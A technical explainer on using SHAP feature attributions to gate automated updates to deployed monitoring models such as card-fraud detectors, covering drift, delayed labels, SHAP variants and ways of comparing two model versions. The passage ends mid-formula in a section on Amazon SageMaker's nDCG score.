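# Using SHAP attributions to check automated updates to deployed monitoring systems

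## What is an automated policy update, and where would a check on it sit?

A monitoring system is deployed software that watches a stream of cases and raises alerts, assigns scores or directs someone's attention. Banks use such systems to find fraudulent card payments, network operators to find intrusions, and hospitals to find patients whose condition is getting worse. The system's policy is the rule that turns its input into an alert or an action, usually a statistical model with one or more thresholds. Operators keep revising the policy because criminals change their methods and customers change their habits. Many have automated this with a software pipeline that builds a new version from recent cases and installs it. An automated policy update is any change that such a pipeline makes to the policy.

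An update can make a system worse, and the operator may not find out for months. One proposed safeguard uses attributions, which measure how much each input feature contributed to one output of a model. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values are a widely used kind. The operator would compute them for the old and new versions, and hold the update if they differed more than expected.

### The update loop in a card-fraud system

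In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a fraud-detection system modelled on their industrial partner's. A payment request first has to pass the terminal's security checks (PIN, balance, spending limit) and a set of hand-written blocking rules. The system then adds features that describe the cardholder's recent behaviour, such as average spending or the place of the last purchase. Hand-written scoring rules and a trained classifier use all these features to give the payment a fraud score. Investigators have time for only a few cases, so if they can check k alerts a day, the system alerts them to the k payments with the highest estimated probability of fraud.

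Investigators phone the cardholders and mark each alerted payment as genuine or fraudulent. These marks are labels, the correct outputs used to train a classifier. They arrive quickly, but they are few and cover only cards that the current system flagged. Labels for most payments come later, when a cardholder disputes a charge or when a payment has gone undisputed long enough (a month, say) for the company to count it as genuine. At the end of each day, the company retrains the classifier on the labels it has, and the new classifier scores the next day's payments.

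The incumbent is the version now in use, and the candidate is the loop's proposed replacement. A gate is a step that accepts, holds or rejects a candidate before it goes live. The daily cycle above has no gate, so each night's candidate becomes the next day's incumbent.

Other systems wait for an alarm before they retrain. The pipeline in *SmartMLOps Studio* (2025) computes the population stability index, which sorts cases into bins and compares the share in each bin during a reference period, pᵢ, with the share now, qᵢ:

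PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If a bank's payments had split evenly between shops and websites, and three-quarters of them now came from websites, the population stability index would be 0.27, just over the usual limit of 0.25. The pipeline flags the model for retraining when the index passes that limit. A second rule, based on how far performance has fallen, starts the retraining, and the pipeline then evaluates and deploys the new model automatically. *SHERLOCK* (2025), a risk-management system for online commerce, retrains when a seven-day health indicator falls 5% below the level at which it stabilized after the previous update.

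### What an update can change

Retraining changes a model's weights, the internal numbers set during training. An update may also change the feature list. A fraud team might add the number of cards tried from one device in the past hour, and the candidate would then score every payment partly on an input the incumbent did not use.

The alert threshold can change while the model stays fixed. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ant International, a payments company, intervenes on the riskiest 0.5% of payments in its production system. Because that share is fixed, the score at which intervention begins changes as the traffic changes.

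Routing and suppression rules govern what happens after the model has scored a case. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* notes that some recent systems bypass investigators when a payment scores very high and ask the cardholder to confirm it, for instance by text message. An automated updating scheme can work by changing rules alone. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes one built at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where a language model with frozen weights gives each transaction a risk level from 1 to 5 and the system blocks anything at 4 or above. Once a week, a second language-model agent reviews past mistakes and proposes conditions under which a 3 should be blocked or a 4 released. A conventional program tests the proposals on transactions with known outcomes and admits those that clear a statistical bound. In a nine-week replay of production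 data, the main configuration admitted eight new blocking rules and retired two.

Some monitoring systems use a rule trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions directly, rather than comparing a score with a threshold. The rule might choose which detector to run on which part of a network, or which stretch of coast a drone should search next. An update to the rule can change which cases the system observes, and therefore the data used for the next update.

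Which output an attribution check should explain depends on the kind of update. In SR-Fraud, attributions for the frozen model's risk level would be identical before and after every weekly update, even though the set of blocked transactions had changed. To detect such an update, the check would have to explain the policy's final output.

### Why a drift alarm is not evidence for the candidate

Data drift is a change over time in P(X), the distribution of the input features X. In December, for example, more card payments come from websites and the amounts go up, but a payment with given features may be no more likely to be fraudulent than it was in November. Concept drift is a change over time in P(Y | X), the relation between the features and the correct output Y. If fraudsters who used to make one large purchase start to test stolen cards with purchases of a euro or two, a previously harmless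 tiny payment to an unfamiliar merchant becomes a warning sign.

A drift alarm seldom shows what caused it. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a retail site with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and the alarm goes off. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the operator should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the database format may have corrupted the input, in which case someone has to repair the pipeline. Retraining is the wrong response to corrupted input because, as *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) points out, it fits the new model to the fault.

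Even when the world has changed, a drift alarm only detects a change in the data and doesn't show whether the candidate model is any good. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a replacement as the candidate's accuracy minus the incumbent's over the period after the swap. Nobody can observe that difference when deciding whether to replace the incumbent, and a drift detector does not estimate it. A candidate trained on a few days of recent cases may also have learned from far less data than the incumbent. Frequent updates can also make performance worse: in the experiments in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026), the harm from false alarms and excessive updates under mild drift often outweighed the benefit of adapting.

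Alarms based on measured performance can also mislead, because several common measures depend on how frequent fraud is (Prati and de Faria, 2026, *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*). If a detector catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments, about 45% of its alerts are correct when one payment in 100 is fraudulent. When fraud halves to one in 200, only about 29% are correct, although the detector distinguishes fraudulent from genuine payments just as well as before.

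### Why the correct answers arrive late

The direct way to choose between two versions is to run both on recent cases with known answers and count the errors, but recent cases seldom have known answers. Han and colleagues measured how long fraud labels took to arrive for payments made in April and May 2026. Of the labels that had arrived by late October, 66% came within 30 days, 86% within 60, 94% within 90 and 99% within 135. These percentages leave out any fraud still unreported in October, so the real delays are, if anything, longer.

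Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay before outcomes are known at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the lender has to wait for the loan to run its course. Clinical monitors face a similar problem. A forecast that a patient will deteriorate within a week can't be checked until the week is over, and if the staff act on the alert, their treatment may prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it.

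Some outcomes are never observed. A lender does not find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and Prati and de Faria note a similar gap in medical screening. A blocked payment has no later history to examine, so Tan and colleagues had to use similar transactions that the system had let through to estimate how many of its blocks were mistakes.

A fraud team can shorten the wait by having investigators check a small sample of recent payments to compare the two versions. This labelled probe is the most direct evidence available at a gate, but it takes staff time and is weak when the events are rare. If one payment in 500 is fraudulent, a random sample of 100 will contain no fraud about four times in five.

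This is why there is interest in checks that need no labels. Most of them compare the current distribution of inputs or scores with an earlier one, so they cannot detect a change that affects only outcomes. Solozobov simulated this kind of change, pure concept drift, in a set of 1.37 million loans by altering outcomes and leaving the features alone. Four label-free monitors showed exactly zero change. The result follows from the set-up, because a fixed model gives the same inputs the same scores whatever happens to the borrowers afterwards. It means that the absence of change in such monitors does not prove that the incumbent still works.

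### Comparing the attributions of two versions

A comparison of attributions needs no labels either, and it examines the candidate itself. Suppose the average fraud score is 0.05, and the incumbent and candidate both give the same payment a score of 0.70. Attributions divide the 0.65 difference among the features. For the incumbent, 0.40 might come from the distance to the previous purchase, 0.20 from the amount and 0.05 from the hour of the day. For the candidate, only 0.05 might come from the distance and 0.10 from the amount, with the other 0.50 coming from the merchant's identity number. Both versions raise the alert, and a comparison of scores would find no difference. The attributions show that the candidate depends heavily on one field, possibly because a single merchant's records were faulty last month. SHAP calculates these attributions by averaging each feature's contribution over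 every order in which the features could be added.

*Delta-Audit* (2025) examines how a model's reliance on its features shifts from one version to the next, and how those shifts relate to changes in its behaviour. A gate based on this comparison would compute attributions for the incumbent and candidate versions on the same cases, subtract one set from the other, and hold the update if the difference exceeds a limit fixed in advance.

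A good update may also fail this test. After concept drift, a candidate ought to rely on different features, because the old ones no longer separate fraud from honest payments as well as they did. A large difference in attributions is a good reason for someone to examine the candidate before it goes live, but it does not show that the candidate is worse.

### Before release, during a trial, or afterwards

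The check can run before release, on a stored set of past cases, so no customer is exposed to the candidate. Both versions receive identical inputs, so any difference in attributions comes from the versions themselves. But the stored cases may not resemble those the candidate will process after release.

A trial alongside the incumbent solves that problem. The candidate can run in shadow, scoring live cases while only the incumbent's output has any effect. Solozobov mentions that Adyen, a payments company, runs "ghost" models this way to detect divergence. Alternatively, the operator can give the candidate a small share of real traffic, which engineers call a canary release. Sadeghian and colleagues put every retrained model through two canary stages and strictly track when each piece of information becomes available. A comparison of accuracy can use only cases whose labels have arrived,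 so if labels take a month, the first accuracy result takes at least a month. Quantities that depend only on features are available at once. So are attributions, because they need only the model and its inputs, and this is probably the best argument for putting the check in the trial.

However, trials delay good updates along with bad ones. When a retrain was weighted no more heavily than a single wrong prediction, Sadeghian and colleagues got better net results on 11 of 13 data streams by removing the canary, and with it the ability to roll back. In thirteen replays of real network traffic, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues likewise saw no net harm from deploying every update.

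After release, the operator can keep computing attributions for the new version and roll back to the old one if the attributions shift in a worrying direction. By then, the new version's mistakes have already reached customers or patients. The shift is also harder to interpret, because this week's cases differ from last week's and the attributions would have changed somewhat even if the model had not. The operator needs to keep the old version for a rollback anyway, and can avoid this confusion by running it on this week's cases too.

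## What does a SHAP value measure, and which choices change it?

SHAP averages a feature's effect on the output over every order of adding the features, so it needs a stand-in value for each feature not yet added. The formula is fixed, but the operator has to choose the stand-in values, the output to explain and the algorithm. Changing any of these can change the attributions, so an operator who lets them vary may get different attributions for two identical versions of the model.

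### The formula

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game when what each player adds depends on who has already joined. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated a model's features as the players and its output as the winnings, and named the result SHAP. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace this use of Shapley values to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko.

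For a model with d features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and stand-ins replace the rest. The second bracket is therefore what feature i adds once the features in S are in place. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all d! orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The sum is the average of what i adds over all orderings. The output with no actual values in place, v(∅), is the base value.

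Suppose a small fraud model has three yes-or-no features: whether the card is foreign (a), whether it is night (b) and whether the device is new (c). Its score is

f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3ac

so a new device raises the score only if the card is foreign. The payment to explain has all three features, (1, 1, 1), and a score of 0.8. With zeros as stand-ins, the base value is 0.1 and there is 0.7 to divide.

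| Order of adding features | Foreign card adds | Night adds | New device adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| a, c, b | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| b, a, c | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| b, c, a | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.15 |

When the foreign card comes before the new device, the card adds 0.4 to the score and the device adds 0.3. When the device comes first, it adds nothing, and the card then adds 0.7. SHAP averages the two orders, so the 0.3 that needs both features is split equally between them, and the card's SHAP value is 0.55. A SHAP value therefore doesn't predict how much the score would change if the feature changed. If this payment had come from a domestic card, its score would have been 0.7 lower.

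Shapley proved that this is the only formula with all four of the following properties. The values sum to the output minus the base value, here 0.55 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.8 − 0.1. Two features that add the same amount to every set get equal values. A feature that never adds anything gets zero. The values are also linear in the model, so if one score is the sum of two others, its SHAP values are the sums of theirs. Linearity is especially useful at a gate because, if both versions use the same stand-ins, the candidate's SHAP values minus the incumbent's are the SHAP values of the difference between the two scores.

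Lundberg and Lee's version of the proof relies on a property called consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as it did before, the feature's SHAP value cannot fall. So if a feature's SHAP value for a payment falls after a change to the model, the feature must now add less to at least one set.

### Two ways to treat an absent feature

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in a value. Operators usually average over a collection of past cases, called the background set, rather than using zeros. There are two ways to take this average.

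Interventional SHAP values keep the actual values of the features in S, copy the other features from each background case in turn, and average the resulting outputs. They ignore whether the combinations are realistic. Conditional SHAP values average only over cases that are consistent with the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The two definitions agree when the features are independent. Suppose instead that the bank's customers use foreign cards only at night and domestic cards only by day, that half of all payments are foreign, and that half of each group come from a new device. The average score is then 0.375, and the payment (1, 1, 1) has these values:

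| Feature | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign card | 0.3125 | 0.15 |
| Night | 0 | 0.15 |
| New device | 0.1125 | 0.125 |
| Sum | 0.425 | 0.425 |

At this bank, the card is always foreign at night, so learning that it is night raises the expected score from 0.375 to 0.65. The conditional definition therefore gives night (b) as much credit as the foreign card, although the formula for the score does not use b. Only the interventional definition guarantees a value of zero for a feature that the function never uses.

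Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP values made body mass index look important, although it was not an input, because it correlates with the inputs.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the right definition depends on the purpose. One experiment ranked loan applicants' features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of the top-ranked features with their averages. The model's predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. In a simulated drug trial, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the conditional ranking identified more of those genes. An operator checking an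 update before deployment wants to know what the updated model does with its inputs. This is closer to the loan problem, so it favours interventional values.

A weakness of interventional values is that computing them requires running the model on cases unlike any in its training data, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes as an out-of-distribution problem. In the example, these cases include foreign cards used by day. Two versions can therefore give every real payment the same score and still have different attributions. If a candidate used b wherever the incumbent used a, every payment at this bank would keep its score, but the 0.3125 would move from the foreign card to night. Conditional values would not change. The operator might find the change in interventional values a useful warning, because the two versions' scores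 would diverge as soon as someone used a foreign card by day.

Conditional values are also hard to compute, because the software has to estimate how the absent features depend on the present ones for every set S. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that these estimates are generally biased and that their error is hard to measure except on artificial data.

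The name SHAP does not indicate whether a tool computes conditional or interventional values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional expectations, but then assumed independent features to make the computation practical, which produces interventional values.

### Choosing the background set

The background set determines what the payment is compared with. Against a baseline of zeros, the foreign card had a SHAP value of 0.55. Against the bank's usual mix of payments, it had 0.3125. If the background contained only night-time payments from foreign cards on familiar devices, the base value would be 0.5, the foreign card would get zero and the new device would get 0.3. Each value is correct for its own background. The last background shows why this payment scores higher than other foreign-card payments, so the foreign card, which they all share, gets zero.

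For a gate, a sample of ordinary recent cases is a sensible background, provided that both versions use the same one. (A background that moves with the data can itself produce attribution drift.)

The background sample also has to be large enough. In *Addressing Stability in Classifier Explanations*, Samiei, Roy and colleagues twice explained a neural network's score for the same case, using a network from Google's work against abusive advertising. The two runs ranked the features differently because the background values were chosen at random. The features ranked second in each run were different and pushed the score in opposite directions. For most features, averaging over about 60 samples gave a steady estimate of the output with that feature absent, and the team settled on roughly 100 for each set S. They warn that the number varies from model to model.

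Chen, Covert and colleagues consider a random sample safe when the background is large. When it is small, they suggest clustering the data first so that the few chosen cases cover the full range of the data. Software limits can make either sample unrepresentative. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) report in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* that the SHAP package's tree explainer silently used only the first 100 rows of any longer background table. If the operator had sorted the table by date, those rows might all come from the same few minutes.

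### Which output to explain

A fraud model can express its output as a probability p or as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, but a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04. Since most payments have scores near zero, a comparison in log-odds gives a lot of weight to changes among payments that nobody would investigate. Probabilities are usually better for a fraud team that checks only the highest scores. Log-odds may suit a patient monitor that raises an alert at a risk of 2%, because a rise from 1% to 2% matters a lot there.

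SHAP values in log-odds can be computed in two ways. The SHAP package's documentation describes an option that averages probabilities and then converts the average to log-odds. For the bank above, this gives a base value of −0.51, whereas averaging the log-odds directly gives −0.75.

With default settings, the units can also change without warning. The package's tree explainer uses the model's "raw" output, which is usually log-odds for a boosted-tree classifier but usually a probability for a random forest. If an update replaced one type of model with the other, the attributions would change scale even if both models gave every payment the same probability.

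A model with several classes has separate SHAP values for each class. In a three-class example in Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation, the same feature has a value of 0.83 for one class, −0.72 for another and −0.13 for the third, and each class has its own base value. The operator should choose one class and compute SHAP values for it in both versions of the model. Explaining each version's predicted class instead would mean comparing different outputs whenever the versions disagree.

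The operator can also explain the alert instead of the score. Suppose the bank raises an alert at 0.7 or above. With zeros as stand-ins, the example payment reaches that level only when both the foreign card and the new device are present, so each has a SHAP value of 0.5 for the alert. If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.4, the foreign card alone is enough. Its value rises to 1 and the device's falls to 0, while the attributions for the score stay at 0.55 and 0.15. Attributions for the alert don't reflect changes in the score that don't cross the threshold, so there is a good case for explaining both the alert and the score.

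### How the software computes the values

The exact formula needs v(S) for all 2ᵈ sets of features, about a million when d is 20. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. With more features, the software has to sample the sets or use the model's structure.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model because it needs only the outputs. It draws a sample of sets, computes v(S) for each, and fits a linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are present. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. A set of s features has the weight

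(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one has 70 times the weight of a set of five. The empty and full sets would have infinite weight, so the software makes the regression match the base value and the actual output exactly. A regression on all 2ᵈ sets would return the exact SHAP values.

By default, the RAPIDS implementation uses 2d + 2,048 evaluations to explain one prediction, where d is the number of features. A model with 30 features therefore needs 2,108 evaluations. If each evaluation averages over 100 background cases, the model runs about 210,000 times to explain its prediction for a single payment.

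The result still contains sampling error. *Adalina* (2026) gives a worst-case bound for an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP, in which halving the error takes four times as many evaluations. For 30 features and a score between 0 and 1, the bound requires about 300,000 evaluations to keep the combined error of all the attributions below 0.1 with 95% probability. Typical errors are much smaller, but the default number of evaluations may still be too few, so the error should be measured.

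The sampling error also depends on the model. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that KernelSHAP is exact when v is linear and the sampled sets are varied enough to determine the coefficients. The error therefore comes from interactions between features, so a candidate with more interactions than the incumbent may have noisier attributions with the same number of sampled sets.

Recent work tries to get more accurate estimates from the same number of evaluations. LeverageSHAP chooses the size of each set uniformly at random, and *PolySHAP* (2026) reports that this improves the estimates. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that the sample size sufficient to control the secondary error terms grows as d log⁴ d for KernelSHAP and d log² d for LeverageSHAP. *Adalina*, however, finds the same overall growth rate for standard and leverage-based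 sampling in the unbiased variant. A simpler improvement is to pair each sampled set with its complement. In tests by Chen, Covert and colleagues, KernelSHAP with pairing converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that used more samples for the features with the most variable contributions did better.

SHAP values for models built from decision trees can be computed without sampling. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced algorithms, now known as TreeSHAP, that use the structure of the trees to avoid listing every set of features. TreeSHAP has two variants, and repeated runs of either one on the same inputs give identical results.

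Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact interventional SHAP values for a given background set, so the only sampling error comes from the choice of background cases. The original algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of background cases.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background set. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Its running time is proportional to T·L·D², for T trees with L leaves each and depth D. Chen, Covert and colleagues classify its SHAP values as biased estimates of the conditional values.

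This shortcut can give different explanations for trees that compute the same function. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) mentions the problem but describes the path-dependent variant as the most widely used in practice. To see how large the effect can be for the fraud score, suppose 40% of training payments have both a foreign card and a new device, 40% have neither, 10% have only the foreign card, and 10% have only the new device. One tree splits on the card first and another on the device first, and both reproduce the score exactly.

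| Method and tree | Foreign card | New device |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, card first | 0.335 | 0.045 |
| Path-dependent, device first | 0.185 | 0.195 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Retraining can easily change the order of the splits. An operator using path-dependent values could then see a different feature ranked as most important, even when the old and new versions give every possible payment the same score.

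People usually justify the path-dependent variant by its speed, but that advantage has shrunk. Nadel and Wettenstein explained 472,432 payments from a public fraud dataset, using a model with 100 trees and a background of 118,108 cases. Their algorithm took 12 seconds to compute the interventional values on an ordinary processor, and 6 seconds to compute the path-dependent values. For the interventional values, the best earlier method took 245 seconds, and the SHAP package would have taken an estimated 10 days. The new algorithm's advantage over earlier methods may disappear for very deep trees or small datasets.

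Users can easily get the wrong TreeSHAP variant by accident. The SHAP package uses the interventional algorithm by default when the user supplies a background set (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022, *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*). Without one, it uses the path-dependent variant, so forgetting that argument changes the definition of the values.

Faster approximations for neural networks use gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. GradientSHAP picks a random background case x′ and a random point on the straight line from x′ to the actual case x. It multiplies the gradient for feature i at that point by xᵢ − x′ᵢ and averages the results over many draws. More draws reduce the sampling error, but the average may still differ from the Shapley value. For example, if a score equals a²c and both features are 0 in the background case and 1 in the actual case, GradientSHAP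 converges to 2/3 for a and 1/3 for c, while the Shapley formula gives each 1/2.

DeepSHAP instead passes contributions backwards through the network, layer by layer, using a simplified rule for each non-linear step. For a given background it has no sampling error, but the simplified rules introduce a bias that extra computation does not remove. Both methods need far less computation than KernelSHAP on a large network, but they require access to the network's internals. An operator could estimate both methods' errors by comparing their results on a few dozen cases with those from KernelSHAP run with many samples.

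### What to hold fixed when comparing two versions

Sarpong and Commey suggest a procedure for deciding whether two attribution methods really disagree about a model. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their baselines and how they treat absent features. Finally, the analyst measures each method's approximation error against a run that uses more computation. The same checks apply when comparing one method's attributions for two models.

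SHAP values for both versions should therefore be computed on the same reference set, with the same saved background rows, the same definition of an absent feature, and the same output, class and units. Path-dependent TreeSHAP cannot meet this requirement after retraining, because in place of a background set it uses counts stored in each tree, which come from that version's own training data. The base value may differ between versions. It is each version's average output over the shared background, so a change in it is part of the update's effect.

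The feature lists have to match too. If the incumbent stores the merchant's country in one column and the candidate uses fifty yes-or-no columns, the software should add or remove all fifty together, as one feature. If the candidate uses a new feature, the operator can include it in the saved cases for both versions. The incumbent doesn't use that feature, so the feature's interventional SHAP value for the incumbent is zero. If the two versions scale or encode their inputs differently, the operator should explain each version's output in terms of the original inputs and treat the scaling and encoding as part of the model.

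With a sampling method, both versions should use the same random sets. KernelSHAP's standard regression is linear in the outputs, so subtracting two estimates made from the same sets gives the estimate for the difference between the models. Sampling noise from whatever the two versions share cancels. If the sets were drawn separately, the noise from both runs would add up.

Some error will remain. The operator can measure it by explaining the incumbent model twice, using different random sets and different background samples from the same period. The gap between the two runs shows how much SHAP values can differ when the model has not changed.

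## How are attributions compared between the old version and the new one?

Once the operator has explained both versions on the same cases with the same settings, the comparison begins with a subtraction. The attribution difference for feature i and case x is

Δφᵢ(x) = φᵢ(x, candidate) − φᵢ(x, incumbent)

A fraud team with 10,000 reference payments and 36 features gets 360,000 differences in attribution between the two versions, one for each feature of each payment. Few of them will be exactly zero after a real retrain. The team has to reduce them to a handful of numbers and then work out how large those numbers would be after a harmless update.

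### Subtracting the attributions

In the small fraud model used earlier, the incumbent's score is f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3ac, where a is a foreign card, b is night and c is a new device. Suppose a retrain proposes the candidate

g = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.2c

The payment with all three features still gets a score of 0.8. The candidate has no interactions between features, so with zeros as stand-ins, each SHAP value is the feature's coefficient.

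| Feature | Incumbent | Candidate | Attribution difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign card | 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.35 |
| Night | 0 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| New device | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Sum | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

The incumbent ignored the time of day, and night is now the largest contribution to the score.

Each version's SHAP values sum to its output minus its base value. Writing f₀ and g₀ for the two base values, the differences must therefore satisfy

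Σ Δφᵢ(x) = [g(x) − f(x)] − [g₀ − f₀]

Both brackets are zero in the table, but the base value usually changes. With the bank's ordinary mix of payments as the background, the average score rises from 0.375 to 0.45, and the three differences become −0.2125, +0.15 and −0.0125. They sum to −0.075 because the payment's score stayed the same while the base value rose by 0.075. The difference for the new device also changes sign, so a reviewer should give little weight to a small difference computed against a single background.

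If the operator calculates both base values directly from the saved background rows, this equation is a useful check on the software. It usually won't hold if a run used different background rows or explained a different output. The equation also means that the operator can learn nothing from the sum of the differences that they couldn't get from the scores, so any new information is in how the sum is divided among the features.

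### What Delta-Audit found

*Delta-Audit*, from August 2025, tried this subtraction on 45 model changes. It made three changes of settings to each of five types of model (logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests, gradient boosting and nearest neighbours) and repeated them on three small public datasets of breast tumours, wines and handwritten digits. None of the data came from a monitoring system. Both versions in each pair learned from the same cases with the same random seed, so the experiment covers changes of settings but not retraining on new data.

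For each pair of versions, Delta-Audit measured the total size of the attribution differences in a case, Σ|Δφᵢ|, and how much the two versions agreed on the most important features. It also computed two measures that link attributions to behaviour. "Behaviour-attribution coupling" is the correlation, across cases, between Σ|Δφᵢ| and the absolute change in output. "Delta conservation error" is the average gap between the sum of the signed differences and the change in output.

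Substantive changes often gave high coupling. Swapping the kernel of a support vector machine, which changes the shapes its decision boundary can take, gave a coupling of 0.998 on the tumour data. Limiting a random forest's trees to a depth of five gave 0.94. But gradient boosting, a common choice for tabular data such as payments, averaged only 0.17. For those models, the size of the attribution differences was a poor indicator of which cases had changed score.

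Five changes that Delta-Audit calls cosmetic left the ten most important features the same and had a conservation error of zero. These are weak controls, because the old and new settings should produce the same model. Three of the changes only replaced the nearest-neighbour search algorithm, and both algorithms find the same neighbours. A fourth changed how many features a forest considers at each split, from the square root of the total to its base-2 logarithm. For the 13 features in the wine data, both rules round down to 3. The fifth changed the rule for a kernel's width, and both rules give the same width on standardized data like these.

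The same kernel-width change on the wine data had a coupling of 0.956. Since the two versions were almost identical there too, this was probably a correlation between rounding errors. Correlation does not depend on scale, so high coupling does not mean that an update changed anything important.

The largest totals can also be misleading. Raising a forest from 100 trees to 300 mostly reduces random variation, yet it produced the fourth-largest total on the tumour data, 38.8. This is probably because Delta-Audit explained forests in log-odds, which under its formula reach about 21 when every tree predicts the same class but fall to 5.7 if one tree in 300 predicts the other class.

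Delta-Audit used occlusion rather than SHAP. Occlusion replaces one feature with a typical value and records how far the output falls. With zero as the replacement value, the incumbent's attributions for the example payment are 0.7 for the foreign card and 0.3 for the new device. These sum to 1.0, although there is only 0.7 to divide, because each feature gets full credit for the 0.3 that is added only when both are present. The attribution differences are then −0.5, +0.3 and −0.1. They sum to −0.3 even though the payment's score did not change, and the difference for the new device has the opposite sign under SHAP.

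On real data, this double counting was large. For the forest with the depth limit, the conservation error was 62 and the total size of the differences was 79. With SHAP and a fixed background, the error would be the absolute change in base value, which is the same for every case, so the measure would no longer be useful. The subtraction and most of the summaries carry over to SHAP, but the numerical results and the suggested limits do not. One such limit treats a Jensen–Shannon divergence (explained below) above 0.15 as risky. Delta-Audit offers these limits as engineering defaults and did not test them on updates known to be harmful.

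### Reducing the differences to a few numbers

The simplest summary is the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature over the reference set. For the bank's mix of payments, between the old version and the new one, it falls from 0.275 to 0.10 for the foreign card, and rises from 0 to 0.15 for night and from 0.075 to 0.10 for the new device. The summary uses absolute values because a foreign card raises the score of half the payments and a domestic card lowers the score of the other half, so the plain average for this feature is zero in both versions.

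Averaging absolute SHAP values discards the direction of each effect. Suppose a feature adds 0.1 to the old version's score at night and subtracts 0.1 by day, and does the reverse in a faulty new version. The mean absolute value is 0.1 for both versions. If the operator first subtracts one version's attributions from the other's, case by case, and then averages the absolute differences, the result is 0.2. This method is better whenever attributions are available for the same cases from both versions.

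Any average can also dilute a change that affects only a few cases. If a merchant's identity number adds 0.5 to the score of one payment in 500, the average attribution moves by only 0.001. The operator should also look at the largest individual differences.

Other summaries compare rankings. Delta-Audit's rank overlap divides the number of features in both top-ten lists by the number in either. If the lists share nine features, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) compares whole rankings while a language model is training. It explains the same examples after each pass through the training data, calculates 1 minus the Spearman rank correlation between successive explanations, and averages over the examples.

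Feature rankings can stay nearly the same while attribution values change a great deal. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) took a random forest that predicts income from census data and, without changing the forest, replaced exact ages with three broad age bands. The SHAP value for age moved by a median of 0.0215, about 59 times as much as when Patel reran KernelSHAP with a new seed. The median rank correlation between the old and new explanations was still 0.979, and in the typical case the top three features stayed the same. The predicted class changed for only 5.8% of the 120 people. A check on rankings or predicted classes would have found almost nothing, although 94% of the people had an unusually large change in the age attribution with no change of class.

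The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares shares instead of ranks. It divides each version's absolute attributions by their total to get two sets of shares, p and q, and takes their average m. Then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The result ranges from 0 when the shares are identical to ln 2, about 0.69, when the two versions use no features in common. For the payment in the table, it is 0.21. The result is also 0 if every attribution halves or changes sign between versions, because the shares stay the same.

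Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor, a cloud service that tracks deployed models, uses a score from search-engine evaluation called nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe the calculation. Let a(f) be a feature's attribution in the baseline data. List the features once in their baseline order, f₁, f₂ and so on, and once in their new order, f′₁, f′₂ and so on. Then

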